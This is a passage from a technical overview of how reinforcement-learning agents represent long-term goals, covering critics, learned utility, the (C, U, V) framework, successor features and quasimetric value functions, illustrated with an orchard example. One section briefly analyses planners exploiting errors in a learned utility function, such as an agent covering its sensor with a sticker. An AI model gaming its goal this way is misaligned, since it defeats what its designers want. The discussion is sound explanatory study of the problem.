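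Even the basic needs are partly proxies. Werbos notes that the motivational system often uses easily measured variables to indicate things that matter more to the animal but are harder to measure. Blood sugar is easier to detect than long-term health, just as a sensor reading is easier to obtain than the condition of a tree. Fixing U prevents learning from changing it, but U may still be a poor measure of what its designer wanted.

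In the simplest form of learning, each round of updates extends the Critic's foresight by one time step. If a step lasts a quarter of a second, an hour's foresight takes 14,400 rounds. Werbos therefore proposes that higher parts of the brain group time into longer blocks organised around tasks.

### Looking ahead and estimating the rest

An agent with a good world model can look further than one step before it relies on its value estimate. Werbos points out that a controller can calculate several steps explicitly and use learned values for everything beyond them. A planner that searches d steps ahead gives each plan the score

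r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵈ⁻¹r_d + γᵈV(s_d)

where s_d is the state in which the plan ends. The rewards in the formula come from the model, and V(s_d) stands for the rest of the future. Chess programs have long worked in this way, because no program can search from the opening to every possible checkmate.

The search reduces the effect of errors in V because it multiplies V's estimate of the final state by γᵈ. With γ = 0.9 and d = 10, γᵈ is about 0.35, so if V rates the final state 2 too high, the plan looks 0.7 better than it is. An error that raises the estimates of all final states equally has no effect on the choice. If V overrates the final state of one plan and underrates that of a competing plan, the two errors add up in the comparison.

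Searching ahead does less to reduce the effect of errors in V when the agent gives more weight to the distant future. At γ = 0.99, about 90 per cent of an error remains after a ten-step search, and the planner would have to search about 105 steps to reduce it to 35 per cent. An agent with a very long-term goal therefore depends heavily on V even if it searches well beyond the next step.

A short search can still make up for a bad estimate. The orchard agent that valued the standing trees at 2 stripped them at once for a reward of 3. If it looks two seasons ahead, it finds that tending now and stripping next year is worth 3.7, so it tends the trees this season. Next season it makes the same calculation and postpones stripping again. It therefore tends the trees forever, which is the best policy, even though it always plans to strip them a year later. This good result is partly luck, because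 the same moving window kept the timber agent from ever selling.

Search also has drawbacks. With two actions per step there are 1,024 plans of ten steps, and with ten actions there are ten billion. Errors in the world model can build up along a plan. Because the planner picks the plan with the highest score, it also favours plans whose final states V happens to overrate, and a wider search gives it more of these to choose from.

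MuZero and Dreamer both combine a learned world model with a learned value function. DeepMind's MuZero searches ahead in board games without being given the rules. Its model predicts the rewards, values and promising actions that the search uses. Dreamer trains a critic and a policy on short imagined sequences from its world model, and the critic estimates the value of what happens after a sequence ends. When it acts, Dreamer follows the trained policy without searching.

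In both cases, the designer of the game or task decides what earns reward, but the agent has to learn to predict it because imagined actions earn no real reward. Werbos describes his approach as similar to reinforcement learning, except that the controller may know its utility function, which lets it score an imagined state directly. An agent that only receives rewards needs a *reward model*, a learned prediction of what each step will earn, and errors in this model can mislead the planner just as errors in V can.

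### Built-in drives and learned forecasts

Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal for an autonomous agent has a similar division, but in terms of costs to minimise. An *intrinsic cost*, which learning cannot change, measures the agent's immediate discomfort, the counterpart of pain or hunger. A trainable critic predicts how much intrinsic cost will follow from a state. The agent uses its world model to predict the results of different actions and looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.

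The fixed part of this design is deliberately simple and immediate, so the critic has to supply most of the foresight. An orchard agent might have an intrinsic cost for each dead tree it detects. It would learn that a dry summer leads to dead trees, and that an empty reservoir in spring leads to trouble in summer. The critic could make the agent fill the reservoir months ahead, but only because the designer had built in a cost that the agent would eventually encounter. If nobody could detect a goal's success until after the agent had stopped running, the designer would need to build in an earlier sign instead.

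Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, divides the brain into a *steering subsystem* of innate drives and a *learning subsystem* that builds up knowledge during life. The steering subsystem includes the hypothalamus, as Werbos's motivational system does. Learned predictors, which Byrnes calls *thought assessors*, predict how the steering subsystem will react to what the agent is thinking about. The steering subsystem uses these predictions to judge the thought, so the agent keeps an attractive plan and drops an unattractive one for something else.

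This design differs from a single critic mainly in making several forecasts, which concern thoughts and not just states of the world. A grower can find the idea of a century-old orchard appealing without ever having seen one, if the idea connects to things that innate drives have rewarded. An agent can thus form very long-term goals from short-term drives, but those goals depend on its experience and on how it has learned to think about that experience. Two agents with identical drives could therefore adopt different goals, and a designer who controls only the drives has limited control over their goals.

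### Learning the utility function as well

In these designs, someone has to write or build the fixed part. This is easy in chess, because the rules define a win. Critics of fixed utility functions argue that doing so is practically impossible for complex goals in the open world, and that any capable agent will have to learn its utility function too.

Part of their argument is that the utility function can cause problems whether its input is the agent's observations or its internal picture of the world. If utility depends on current observations, an agent that wants to see living trees loses utility when it looks away to order fertiliser, so it may spend its time staring at the orchard. A new or broken camera can also change the readings on which the function depends. If utility depends on the agent's internal picture of the world, the designer faces the same matching problem as in Hibbard's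 proposal, and a match that once worked may fail when the agent learns a better representation.

The proposed alternative is to learn utility from examples. People score a range of situations, and a network learns to score new ones. Both parts of the agent may be neural networks, but the utility network learns which situations people consider good, while the value network learns V, or which situations lead to good ones later. For an orchard, the utility network could learn from photographs rated by the owner, but the value network would need information about what happened to the trees afterwards.

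Supporters of this approach argue that people can correct a misunderstanding after deployment by adding examples. They also hope that if the agent uses similar networks for utility and for its world model, its grasp of what people want might improve along with its other abilities. This may not happen, because a planner searches for the situation that the utility network scores highest, including situations that score highly by mistake. A network that recognises trees in ordinary photographs is under less pressure, because the photographs weren't chosen for their scores.

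Suppose the network wrongly gives a perfect score to one imagined orchard in every thousand, and that these mistakes are independent. A planner that considers 1,000 plans has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one such mistake, and with 10,000 plans the chance is over 99.99 per cent. If correctly scored plans receive slightly less than a perfect score, the planner will choose a wrongly scored one whenever it finds one. A more thorough search can therefore lead to worse results, even though the network is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

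Advocates of learned utility reply that plans exploiting such mistakes would be fitted to random noise, so the agent's behaviour would become incoherent before it could pursue an alien goal effectively. Opponents answer that an agent can act coherently on any utility function, including a badly mistaken one. The opponents' argument is stronger, because an agent that covers its sensor with a sticker still plans and acts effectively despite having the wrong goal. Some errors may produce erratic, useless plans, but a designer cannot count on all of them doing so.

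Utility can also be learned first and fixed later, if the designer trains the utility network on examples and then freezes it. Freezing it keeps later experience from changing the agent's goal, but also keeps later examples from correcting that goal.

### Skills and values in the (C, U, V) framework

He, Fang and colleagues (2026) go further in *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* and let the agent's set of values grow. They aim to describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the level of human abilities. Their letters differ in meaning from those used so far. U is a set of skills, such as recognising objects or planning movements. V is a set of value functions for things like health, wealth and peace. C is the *cognitive architecture*, which selects skills and values and turns them into tasks. Their V therefore defines what counts, as a utility function does,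 and they have no separate letter for expected future value.

The values have three levels. V₀ covers the individual's own interests, including health, safety, food and comfort. V₊ covers relations with other individuals, such as belonging, reputation and responsibility. V₊₊ covers society, with values such as democracy and the rule of law. An agent starts at the lowest level and adds higher values as it satisfies the lower ones, either on its own or by following the example of experienced agents. Skills develop through three corresponding levels, because concern for other people is of little use without some ability to understand them.

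In the running example of He and colleagues, the agent is hungry in a kitchen. It proceeds as follows:

1. The *value selector* decides which values matter now, here those connected with food. Its inputs are V and the agent's profile, a set of parameters that represents its character, upbringing and culture. For each value, the output shows whether the agent has activated it.
2. The *skill selector* picks skills that can serve these values, such as recognising food, reading a recipe and reaching for objects.
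3. With these skills, the agent builds a *parse graph* of the kitchen. This is a diagram whose nodes are things like a pot and a stove, and whose links are relations like "the pot is on the stove".
4. It then generates graphs of possible future kitchens in which the selected values would be higher, for example one with a cooked meal.
5. The path from the present graph to a future one defines a task. The agent gives the task a reward and learns a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of these rewards.
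6. Finally, the agent observes how its values have changed and adjusts its skills and both selectors.

The fifth step is ordinary reinforcement learning. The framework adds an account of where the reward comes from. A standard agent receives one reward function and keeps it, whereas this agent makes a new one for each task. He and colleagues consider this essential for an agent that must decide for itself what to do.

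They also define two ideals. A system is *cognitively complete* for a scene if some setting of its parameters can generate every reasonable human understanding of that scene. It is *task complete* if it can find all the future graphs that would raise its values, and a path to each of them. These definitions describe success without giving a method for achieving it. In particular, the value of a graph is an unknown function that the agent has to discover through feedback, and He and colleagues give no rule for learning it.

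### Near and distant values

The framework's discount factor applies only to rewards within a task. It does not determine how much the agent should sacrifice in one task for the sake of another, or for a value that it has not selected. He and colleagues recognise the problem, noting that their agent may have to choose between a quick, unhealthy snack and a nutritious meal that takes longer. They write that this requires "sophisticated mechanisms for evaluating trade-offs and predicting outcomes", but do not specify the mechanisms. The agent's profile determines whether health comes before wealth, but the framework has no equation for comparing a little health now with more health in ten years.

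Suppose the agent managing the orchard has two values, income and living trees, and selects one each season. For nine seasons it selects living trees and tends them. In the tenth it selects income, sets itself the task of earning as much as possible that season, and strips the trees. Selecting living trees again in the eleventh season is too late to save them. A selector that is right nine times out of ten can still destroy the orchard, because it does not have to account for the lasting damage from a temporary choice.

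A designer could prevent this by giving the selector a long-term value function over all the agent's values. The agent would then compare the total future effect of each task, including its effect on values that are not urgent now. But the designer would have to choose weights between the values and a discount factor for each, which the framework does not specify. If the discount factors differ, the agent also faces the problem Pitis found with work and play, where combining two consistent aims produces inconsistent behaviour.

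Moving up the levels does not settle the matter either, because they classify values by whom they concern, not by how far ahead they lie. A society's water supply in fifty years belongs to V₊₊, but tomorrow's vote may belong there too, and an individual's own health can be a long-term concern. An agent that turns to society only after meeting its own needs may also postpone the higher values indefinitely, because needs such as hunger recur every day.

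The feedback to the selector creates another difficulty. He and colleagues suggest that an agent that regularly earns more reward when it prioritises health might give health more weight. But it may earn more only because health is easy to improve, so an agent that followed this rule strictly would drift towards easy goals. They also favour giving AI systems clear values in advance, which is hard to combine with a value system that expands and reweights itself, unless some values are protected from change.

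### What the convergence results assume

He and colleagues ask whether skills, values and architecture ever stop developing. They use the example of a monkey, which may stop learning for several reasons. It may have reached the limits of its abilities; it cannot learn to fly, for example. It may see no value in learning more once it can feed itself and reproduce. Or its cognitive architecture may be unable to find new skills or values to pursue.

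Their mathematics treats C, U and V together as a list of numbers x that changes continuously over time, and covers three cases.

In the linear case, dx/dt = Ax, where A is a fixed symmetric matrix. If all the eigenvalues of A are negative, the system converges, with x shrinking exponentially to zero wherever it starts. This can describe an agent that returns to a known resting point, with x as its distance from that point, but not one that discovers new values. Symmetry is also a strong assumption. It means that skills influence values at exactly the same rate as values influence skills, and nothing about the monkey suggests this. He and colleagues also mention periodic behaviour as a possibility, but a real symmetric matrix cannot produce it.

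The second case supposes that change spreads through the system by diffusion, as heat spreads through metal. Here the result concerns the accuracy of a calculation. If a computer follows the system up to time T in K equal steps, its error is at most

(T‖L‖/2K)(exp(T‖L‖) − 1) × ‖x₀‖

where ‖L‖ is the strength of the diffusion and ‖x₀‖ is the size of the starting state. When T‖L‖ is 1, a hundred steps keep the error below 1 per cent of the starting size. When T‖L‖ is 10, the same guarantee takes about 11 million steps. The formula shows how precisely one could forecast such an agent's development if the diffusion rule were known. It does not support the rule itself.

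In the third case, the whole system moves downhill on a smooth function F. F therefore never increases, and its value settles if it has a lower limit. The agent's skills and values may still keep changing. To show that they settle too, He and colleagues add a condition on the shape of F near a minimum, which stops the slope from flattening out too quickly. They also prove that if two systems start slightly apart near a *saddle point*, where F slopes down in some directions and up in others, at least one will move away from it.

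These are standard kinds of result about equations, and they are relevant to an agent only if its development follows such an equation. He et al. do not identify what F would measure in a real agent, or explain why revising the agent's values would lower it. The equations also use a fixed list of numbers, so to describe an agent that gains new values, the list would have to include every possible value from the start, with most of them inactive. A monkey that sees no point in further learning has also converged, so convergence would not show that the final values are good.

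The paper defines terms for describing agents that choose their own tasks and lists the parts such an agent would need. It reports no experiments, so it provides no evidence that the parts work together.

### The Tong test

Some of the same researchers had earlier proposed a way to test this kind of agent. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), named after the Chinese word for "general", describes a simulated three-dimensional world in which an agent deals with objects and people. It calls its scheme a U-V dual system, where U is again ability and V is the agent's own values.

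Peng and colleagues distinguish these values from value in reinforcement learning, which is specific to a particular task. In their sense, a value can be a lasting preference, across all tasks, for tidiness over mess or cooperation over competition.

The test rates an agent on vision, language, reasoning, motor skills, learning and values. Each has five levels, and the values range from survival to the good of the group. In ability tasks, the agent must turn one kind of situation into another, for example by filling an empty cup. To test values, the testers give the agent no instructions and watch what it chooses to do. If it moves a cup away from the edge of a table, this counts as evidence that it values safety. The platform generates new scenes each time so that agents cannot memorise the answers.

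It is sensible to observe what an agent does when nobody has given it a goal, but the results are hard to interpret. An agent may leave the cup alone because it does not care, has not noticed the cup, or does not know that cups break. An agent that moves the cup may value tidiness, or may have learned from similar scenes that testers approve of this. The platform can also supply missing abilities from its own software library, so an agent's choices may partly reflect that software.

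The cup scene also tests only a short horizon, because the danger is visible and moving the cup takes almost no effort. To learn how an agent weighs the distant future, testers would need scenes in which it has to give up something substantial now for a benefit much later. A simulated orchard that runs for fifty seasons would be one example.

Peng and colleagues do not score any agent. In the abstract of the ICLR talk *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the speaker claims that TongTong, a simulated little girl with her own value system, performs on the test at the level of a three- or four-year-old child. The abstract gives no scores or task details, so it does not show whether the agent's values or its division into C, U and V contributed to the result.

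### Where each design puts the long-term goal

The designs differ most in who controls the standard the agent uses to judge its future. In the table, U means the function that defines the goal. For the (C, U, V) framework, U therefore refers to the values that He and colleagues call V.

| Design | Who fixes U | What the agent learns | Where long-term goals reside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive critic (Werbos) | The user, or in mammals the primary motivational system | World model, J and policy | In U added up over the future, with J as the estimate that guides action |
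| MuZero and Dreamer | The designer of the game or task | World model, reward predictions, V and policy | In the return, with V covering everything beyond the planned or imagined steps |
| LeCun's proposal | The designer, through a hard-wired intrinsic cost | World model and critic | In the critic's forecasts of later cost |
| Byrnes's brain-like design | The designer of the innate drives | World model and predictors that assess thoughts | In plans and ideas that the drives have come to favour through learning |
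| Learned utility | The people who supply the examples, together with the learning method | Utility function, world model and usually V | In the learned utility function, including its mistakes |
| (C, U, V) framework (He and colleagues) | The designer at first, then demonstrations, feedback and the agent's own development | Skills, selectors, parse graphs, policies and new values | In any of the three levels of values, but only while the selector activates them |

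## Choosing a value function that covers many goals

In most of the designs above, the critic estimates how much of one fixed utility is still to come. If the orchard's owner starts to care about wildlife as well as fruit, the agent has to learn a new estimate. Much of what it knew is still true, though, since trees grow at the same rate whatever the owner wants. Several kinds of value function let the agent reuse this knowledge for more than one goal. They differ in how the agent learns them and in which goals they can express.

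### Predicting any signal

A designer can keep the form of a value function and change what it adds up. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, define a *general value function* by four choices:

- a policy π that the agent is assumed to follow
- a signal r to add up at each step, which need not be the agent's reward
- a function γ that gives, for each state, the probability that the sum continues when the agent arrives there
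- a final amount z, added when the sum stops

The general value of an action is the expected total if the agent takes that action and then follows π until the sum stops. The usual action value is the special case in which the probability of continuing is constant (the discount factor) and there is no final amount. To predict how many moves a game will last, the designer sets the amount added at each step, r, to 1 and the final amount, z, to 0. The sum can stop even if the agent carries on. For example, an orchard agent could predict how many seasons its water will last by adding 1 for every season until the reservoir runs dry.

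The agent learns these predictions by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which trains each estimate towards the next signal plus a later estimate. After a step to state s′, the target is

r(s′) + (1 − γ(s′)) z(s′) + γ(s′) q(s′)

where q(s′) is the current estimate for s′, averaged over the actions that π might take there.

A robot can follow only one policy at a time, but its predictions may concern many. Sutton and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that learns about a policy π from short stretches of experience in which the robot's actions happen to match it. Their system, Horde, learns many value functions in parallel on a mobile robot. Some only predict, and others learn to achieve something by choosing the action with the highest estimate. One function can also use another's output. For example, one might learn the chance of a bump within a few seconds, as a measure of being near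 an obstacle, and another might use that estimate to predict whether following a wall leads near an obstacle.

Each prediction has a definite correct value, so in principle an engineer can check it against what happens. But someone has to choose the four functions for every prediction, and each prediction needs its own learned weights. A thousand predictions about light and bumps would do little to help an owner who starts to care about wildlife. The robot also cannot learn the results of actions it never takes.

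### Taking the goal as an input

In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues proposed *universal value function approximators*, which take a description of the goal as an extra input (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). A single network computes V(s, g), the value of state s for goal g. If it has trained on enough goals, it may also give good estimates for new goals that resemble them.

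In principle, g can describe any goal, but much of the research uses *goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning, where g is a state to reach. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, study the *offline* version, in which the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. It must learn to get from any state to any other in as few steps as possible. If each step costs 1 and nothing is left to chance, the Bellman equation for s ≠ g is

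V∗(s, g) = −1 + maxₐ V∗(s′, g)

with V∗(g, g) = 0. The agent can train on this equation without anyone supplying rewards, because it only has to check whether it has reached g. It can also learn from failed attempts. If it sets out for C and ends up in B, its route is still an example of how to reach B. The technique of replacing the intended goal with the state actually reached is known as *hindsight relabelling*.

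The main weakness is that an ordinary network can give inconsistent values for different goals. It might estimate that getting from A to B takes 5 steps, from B to C another 5, and from A to C 40, even though the agent could go through B. TD learning also trains estimates on other estimates, and Park and colleagues find that the errors build up over long distances.

### Storing expected visits

An agent can learn where its behaviour leads and apply a goal afterwards, instead of training on many goals. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argues that an agent should represent two states similarly if similar states follow them. His *successor representation* stores M(s, s′), the expected number of visits to s′ when starting from s, with later visits discounted more heavily.

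Suppose an agent moves from A to B and from B to C, then stays in C for ever. Let γ be 0.9. Starting from A, it is in A now, which counts as 1. It is in B one step later, which counts as 0.9, and in C at every step after that, which counts as 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.81/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1. The full table is:

| Starting state | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
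| B | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 |

To find the value of a state, the agent multiplies each entry in its row by the reward for a step spent in that state, then adds the results:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

With a reward of 1 in C and none elsewhere, A is worth 8.1. If the designer puts a reward of 2 in B instead, A is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The agent doesn't have to relearn anything, because the visits are the same.

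The table satisfies a Bellman equation with visits in place of rewards. The row for A is one visit to A plus 0.9 times the row for B, or (1, 0, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1, 9) = (1, 0.9, 8.1). An agent can therefore learn the table by TD learning before anyone has chosen a goal. In Horde's terms, each column is a general value function whose signal is 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere.

### Why the visits belong to one policy

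The figure of 1.8 assumes that the agent passes through B and continues to C. If it could stay in B, it would collect 2 at every step from then on, and A would be worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. The table doesn't show this because its visit counts come from a policy that always leaves B. It gives the value of a new goal if the agent keeps behaving as before, which can be far below the value of the best behaviour.

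An agent that knows its available moves can correct some of these errors. In B, leaving at once is worth 2, while staying one more step and then leaving is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, so the agent stays. The comparison is the same at every later step, so it never leaves, which is the best policy.

This correction finds only improvements that come from changing a single action. Suppose the reward is in a new state E, which the agent can reach only from A through D, and the old policy turns back at D. Going to D and then following the old policy never leads to E, so the move from A to D looks worthless.

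The stored visits also depend on how the environment works. If a landslide blocks the way from B to C, the rows for A and B become wrong, and changing the rewards will not correct them.

### Successor features

A table of visits needs an entry for every pair of states, so an environment with 1,000 states needs a million. Barreto and colleagues count features of the agent's experience instead of visits to states. They write the reward at each step as a weighted sum of features,

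r = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

where the features φ describe what happened and the weights w say how much it matters. The *successor features* ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted totals of the features after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Multiplying them by the same weights gives the action value:

Q(s, a) = ψ₁(s, a)w₁ + ψ₂(s, a)w₂ + …

Suppose the orchard agent tracks harvests and wildlife. Tending the trees yields a harvest of 1 and a wildlife score of 0.2 each season. Leaving them idle yields no harvest and a wildlife score of 1. At γ = 0.9, the successor features are (10, 2) for always tending the trees and (0, 10) for always leaving them idle. If a unit of wildlife counts half as much as a unit of harvest, tending is worth 11 and idling 5. If the owner later decides that wildlife counts twice as much as harvest, only w changes, and the same successor features give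 a value of 14 for tending and 20 for idling.

The agent learns ψ by TD learning, with the features in place of rewards. It can learn w by fitting the weighted sum of the features to the rewards it observes. The goal is therefore represented in w, separately from the predictions in ψ of where behaviour leads. If the goal changes, only w needs to change, although ψ still describes the old policy.

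To get around this limit, Barreto and colleagues store successor features for several policies. For a new set of weights, the agent calculates the value of each action under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. They prove that this rule, called *generalised policy improvement*, does at least as well as every stored policy if the values are exact. It can do better than all of them by using different policies in different states. In their simulated navigation tasks, it earned much higher returns than the comparison methods.

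If each value estimate can be wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1, this is 2 at γ = 0.9 but 200 at γ = 0.999, so the guarantee may be of little use for an agent with a very long horizon. A second theorem limits how far the agent's policy can fall short of the best policy for the new goal. That limit is lower when the new weights are close to those of a goal the agent has already solved, but it grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

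The designer still has to choose the features and the policies. If no feature reflects soil depth, no set of weights can make the agent protect it. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the performance guarantees to rewards that are not exact weighted sums of the features. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) addresses which policies to store.

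### Learning from real and mismatched futures

Multiplying the successor representation by 1 − γ turns its visits into probabilities. Starting from A, these are 0.1 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.81 for C. Each is the chance of finding the agent in that state at a random future time, if each extra step of delay is 0.9 times as likely as the one before. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates such probabilities by training a network to distinguish real futures from mismatched ones.

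Training takes four steps:

1. Take a state and action from the agent's recorded experience.
2. Pair them with a state that the agent reached later on the same route, choosing the delay at random as described above.
3. Pair the same state and action with a future state from a random point in the records.
4. Train the network to give the first pair a high score and the second a low one.

The best possible score for goal g is

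f∗(s, a, g) = log( p(g | s, a) / p(g) )

where p(g | s, a) is the probability of finding the agent in g at the random future time, and p(g) is how common g is among future states overall. For example, if C makes up 60 per cent of future states in the records and has a probability of 0.81 from A, the score is log(0.81/0.6), or about 0.3. When the agent compares actions for one goal, p(g) is the same for all of them, so it can simply take the action with the highest score.

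Eysenbach and colleagues prove that p(g | s, a) is an action value for a reward that depends on the chance of being in g at the next step. The agent keeps receiving this reward after it arrives, so the goal is to reach g and stay there. In the chain, passing through B has a value of 0.09, while going there and staying would have a value of 0.9.

Contrastive learning uses a state that the agent reached as its training target, so errors do not pass from one estimate to another. Park and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why it did better on a very large maze than the TD methods they tested, although it failed on their hardest task.

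As with the successor representation, the values describe the policy that collected the data. If the data contains trips from A to B and separate trips from B to C, but none from A to C, the network has no training example in which C is reached from A. An ideal planner would join the two trips, but contrastive training alone is not generally guaranteed to do so. If the data mixes attempts to reach different goals, the network learns values for the average behaviour.

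### Treating value as a one-way distance

Joining trips becomes easier if the value function has to obey the rules of distance. With a cost of 1 per step, no discounting and no element of chance, −V∗(s, g) is the smallest number of steps from s to g. If we write this distance as d(s, g), it is never negative, d(s, s) is 0, and

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

for any intermediate state w. This is the *triangle inequality*, which holds because the best route from s to g cannot be longer than a route through w. A function with these properties is a *quasimetric*. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can differ between the two directions. Stripping an orchard might take one season, and growing it back might take twenty.

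*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) proves that −V∗ is always a quasimetric when the goals are states to reach and no step has a positive reward. It also proves that every quasimetric is −V∗ for some environment. A designer can therefore restrict a network to quasimetrics without ruling out the correct value function.

One such design, the metric residual network, adds an ordinary distance to a one-way term. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it along with an alternative based on unions of intervals. For states x and y on a line, a simple version is

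d(x, y) = |x − y| + max(0, x − y)

The distance from 1 to 3 is then 2, and the distance back is 4. In practice, the network first learns to map each state to many coordinates.

Wang and colleagues train the distance to be as large as possible between randomly chosen pairs of states, while keeping it no larger than the observed cost for each recorded step. They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart they can get. In the earlier example, the records contain one step from A to B and one from B to C. The triangle inequality limits the distance from A to C to 2, and training pushes it up to 2, which is the right value for a trip that does not appear in the records.

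This method assumes that actions have predictable results. Suppose an action has a one-in-ten chance of moving the agent to the next state and otherwise leaves it where it is. The agent needs 10 steps on average, but a single recorded success would limit the distance to at most 1. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) says that earlier quasimetric methods fail in stochastic environments.

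The values of a suboptimal policy need not form a quasimetric. An agent might go from A to B in one step when B is its goal, and from B to C in one step when C is its goal, but take five steps when told to go from A to C. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against simply putting a quasimetric network into a standard algorithm, because the algorithm has to represent the values of suboptimal policies during training.

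### Combining contrastive and quasimetric values

Myers and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method that is meant to handle both chance and imperfect data. They start with a contrastive estimate for the policy that collected the data, use a quasimetric network, and add two conditions. The first sets the distance from a state to the same state with a chosen action to zero, since choosing an action takes no time. By the triangle inequality,

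d(s, g) ≤ d(s, (s, a)) + d((s, a), g) = d((s, a), g)

for every action a. A state is therefore at least as close to the goal as its best action is, even if the data-collecting policy rarely took that action.

The second condition deals with chance:

e^(−d((s, a), g)) = γ × the average of e^(−d(s′, g)) over possible next states s′

Here, a rare success contributes only in proportion to its probability. Myers and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying these conditions gives the optimal distances if the data cover every action in every state. A robot's data rarely cover all of these, so the theorem does not guarantee that the method will find the best route in practice.

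Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train the distance using states several steps ahead on recorded routes. Each update carries information further, but the estimates depend more on past behaviour. For a small environment where the data cover every state and action, they prove that the learned policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data, which is a weaker guarantee than optimality.

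Other recent work concerns what the agent learns between recorded steps. *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits how quickly the distance can change as the agent's state changes. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026) say in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* that this approach assumes the agent can move equally fast in every direction. A car, for example, can't move directly sideways, but it can shift sideways by turning, driving forward, turning back and reversing. In their simplified model, these four movements take 0.1 units of time each and together shift the car 0.01 units sideways. Yamada and colleagues therefore base the limits on where the agent can get within a short period, and handle walls separately. Their method still assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same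 result.

Some methods don't need accurate distances. *NFTR* (2026) uses the triangle inequality to measure the detour an intermediate goal would require. The measured detour, d(s, w) + d(w, g) − d(s, g), can't be negative in a quasimetric network, even before training. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) cautions that methods in this family can be sensitive to a quasimetric assumption that doesn't fit the task.

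### Goals that are not places

The goal "keep the trees alive for ever" is hard to express when every goal must be a single state to reach. A quasimetric measures the distance to the goal and ignores anything that happens after the agent first reaches it. If the goal is a standing orchard and the trees are already standing, the distance is 0, even if the agent strips them next season.

Contrastive values better suit the goal of keeping an orchard alive, because they reward staying in a goal state as well as reaching it. But a living orchard never stays in exactly the same state, since the trees grow and the seasons change, so the designer would have to treat all states with living trees as one state. The value would then measure the discounted share of time for which the trees are alive, and the discount factor γ would determine how much the distant future counts.

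A deadline is easier to express as a set of states the agent can reach. If the state includes the date, "the trees are standing in season fifty" describes such a set. However, every successful plan reaches it in the same number of steps, so the distance to it only shows whether success is possible. An owner worried about blight needs to know how likely success is.

Quasimetrics also cannot represent positive rewards collected on the way to a goal, because their distances can't be negative. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* that these methods rely on a goal-reaching reward and so apply only to goal-conditioned tasks.

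Successor features can express more of what the owner wants. One feature can record whether the trees are alive and another their income, although the agent still discounts both. A general value function can express the undiscounted goal "never let the trees die" in the same way as the earlier reward, with a final amount of −1 if they die. The value is then minus the probability that the trees will ever die under the given policy. Goals that depend on earlier events still need memory, such as a reward machine.

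For the orchard, a designer would do better to use one of these two forms for the main goal and a goal-reaching value for subgoals such as filling the reservoir before summer. The general value function is the closest match to "for ever", but it is hard to learn. Its only non-zero signal comes when the trees die, so an agent whose records contain no dead orchards could fit them perfectly by predicting 0 everywhere, which would imply that no policy puts the trees at risk.

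## Learning values when outcomes come late

An agent has to learn any value function from experience, and for a long-term goal the most informative experience comes last. Suppose the orchard agent has a record of ten seasons in which newly planted saplings yielded nothing until the end of the tenth, when they gave a crop worth 100. All its value estimates start at 0. How soon it learns that planting was worthwhile depends on how it uses the record.

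### Monte Carlo, TD and n-step targets

*Monte Carlo* learning trains each estimate towards the return that actually followed. Without discounting, all ten seasons get a target of 100 at once. One-step TD learning trains each estimate towards the next reward plus the next estimate. If the agent updates all the seasons together, only the tenth season's estimate changes in the first round, because the other nine have no reward and are followed by an estimate of 0. The ninth season's estimate changes in the second round, and the first season's estimate doesn't change until the tenth round.

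*n-step* learning adds up n recorded rewards before it turns to an estimate:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(s′)

Here s′ is the state after n steps. The formula matches the planner's score in the section on architectures, except that the rewards come from the record instead of a world model. With n = 5, the crop's reward takes two rounds to affect the first season's estimate. Setting n to 1 gives one-step TD, and an n large enough to reach the end of the record gives Monte Carlo.

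A Monte Carlo target contains no estimates, so it can't pass on their errors. But it includes the random variation from every season in the record, while a one-step target includes only one season's. If weather changes each season's reward by about 1 in either direction, independently of other seasons, the return over 100 seasons varies by about 10. The agent then needs about 100 complete records, or 10,000 seasons, to reduce the uncertainty in the average return to 1.

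Monte Carlo also measures the value of whatever behaviour produced the record. If a previous manager neglected the trees in season six, the return for planting in season one includes that neglect, even if the agent would never repeat it. One-step TD uses only the recorded action and its immediate result. For everything afterwards, it uses the critic's estimate for the policy the agent wants to follow, so it can learn about good behaviour from mediocre records. Monte Carlo also can't be used for a goal that lies beyond every record, because it needs the actual outcome. n-step learning has some of each problem, in a proportion that depends on n.

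### Small residuals and large errors

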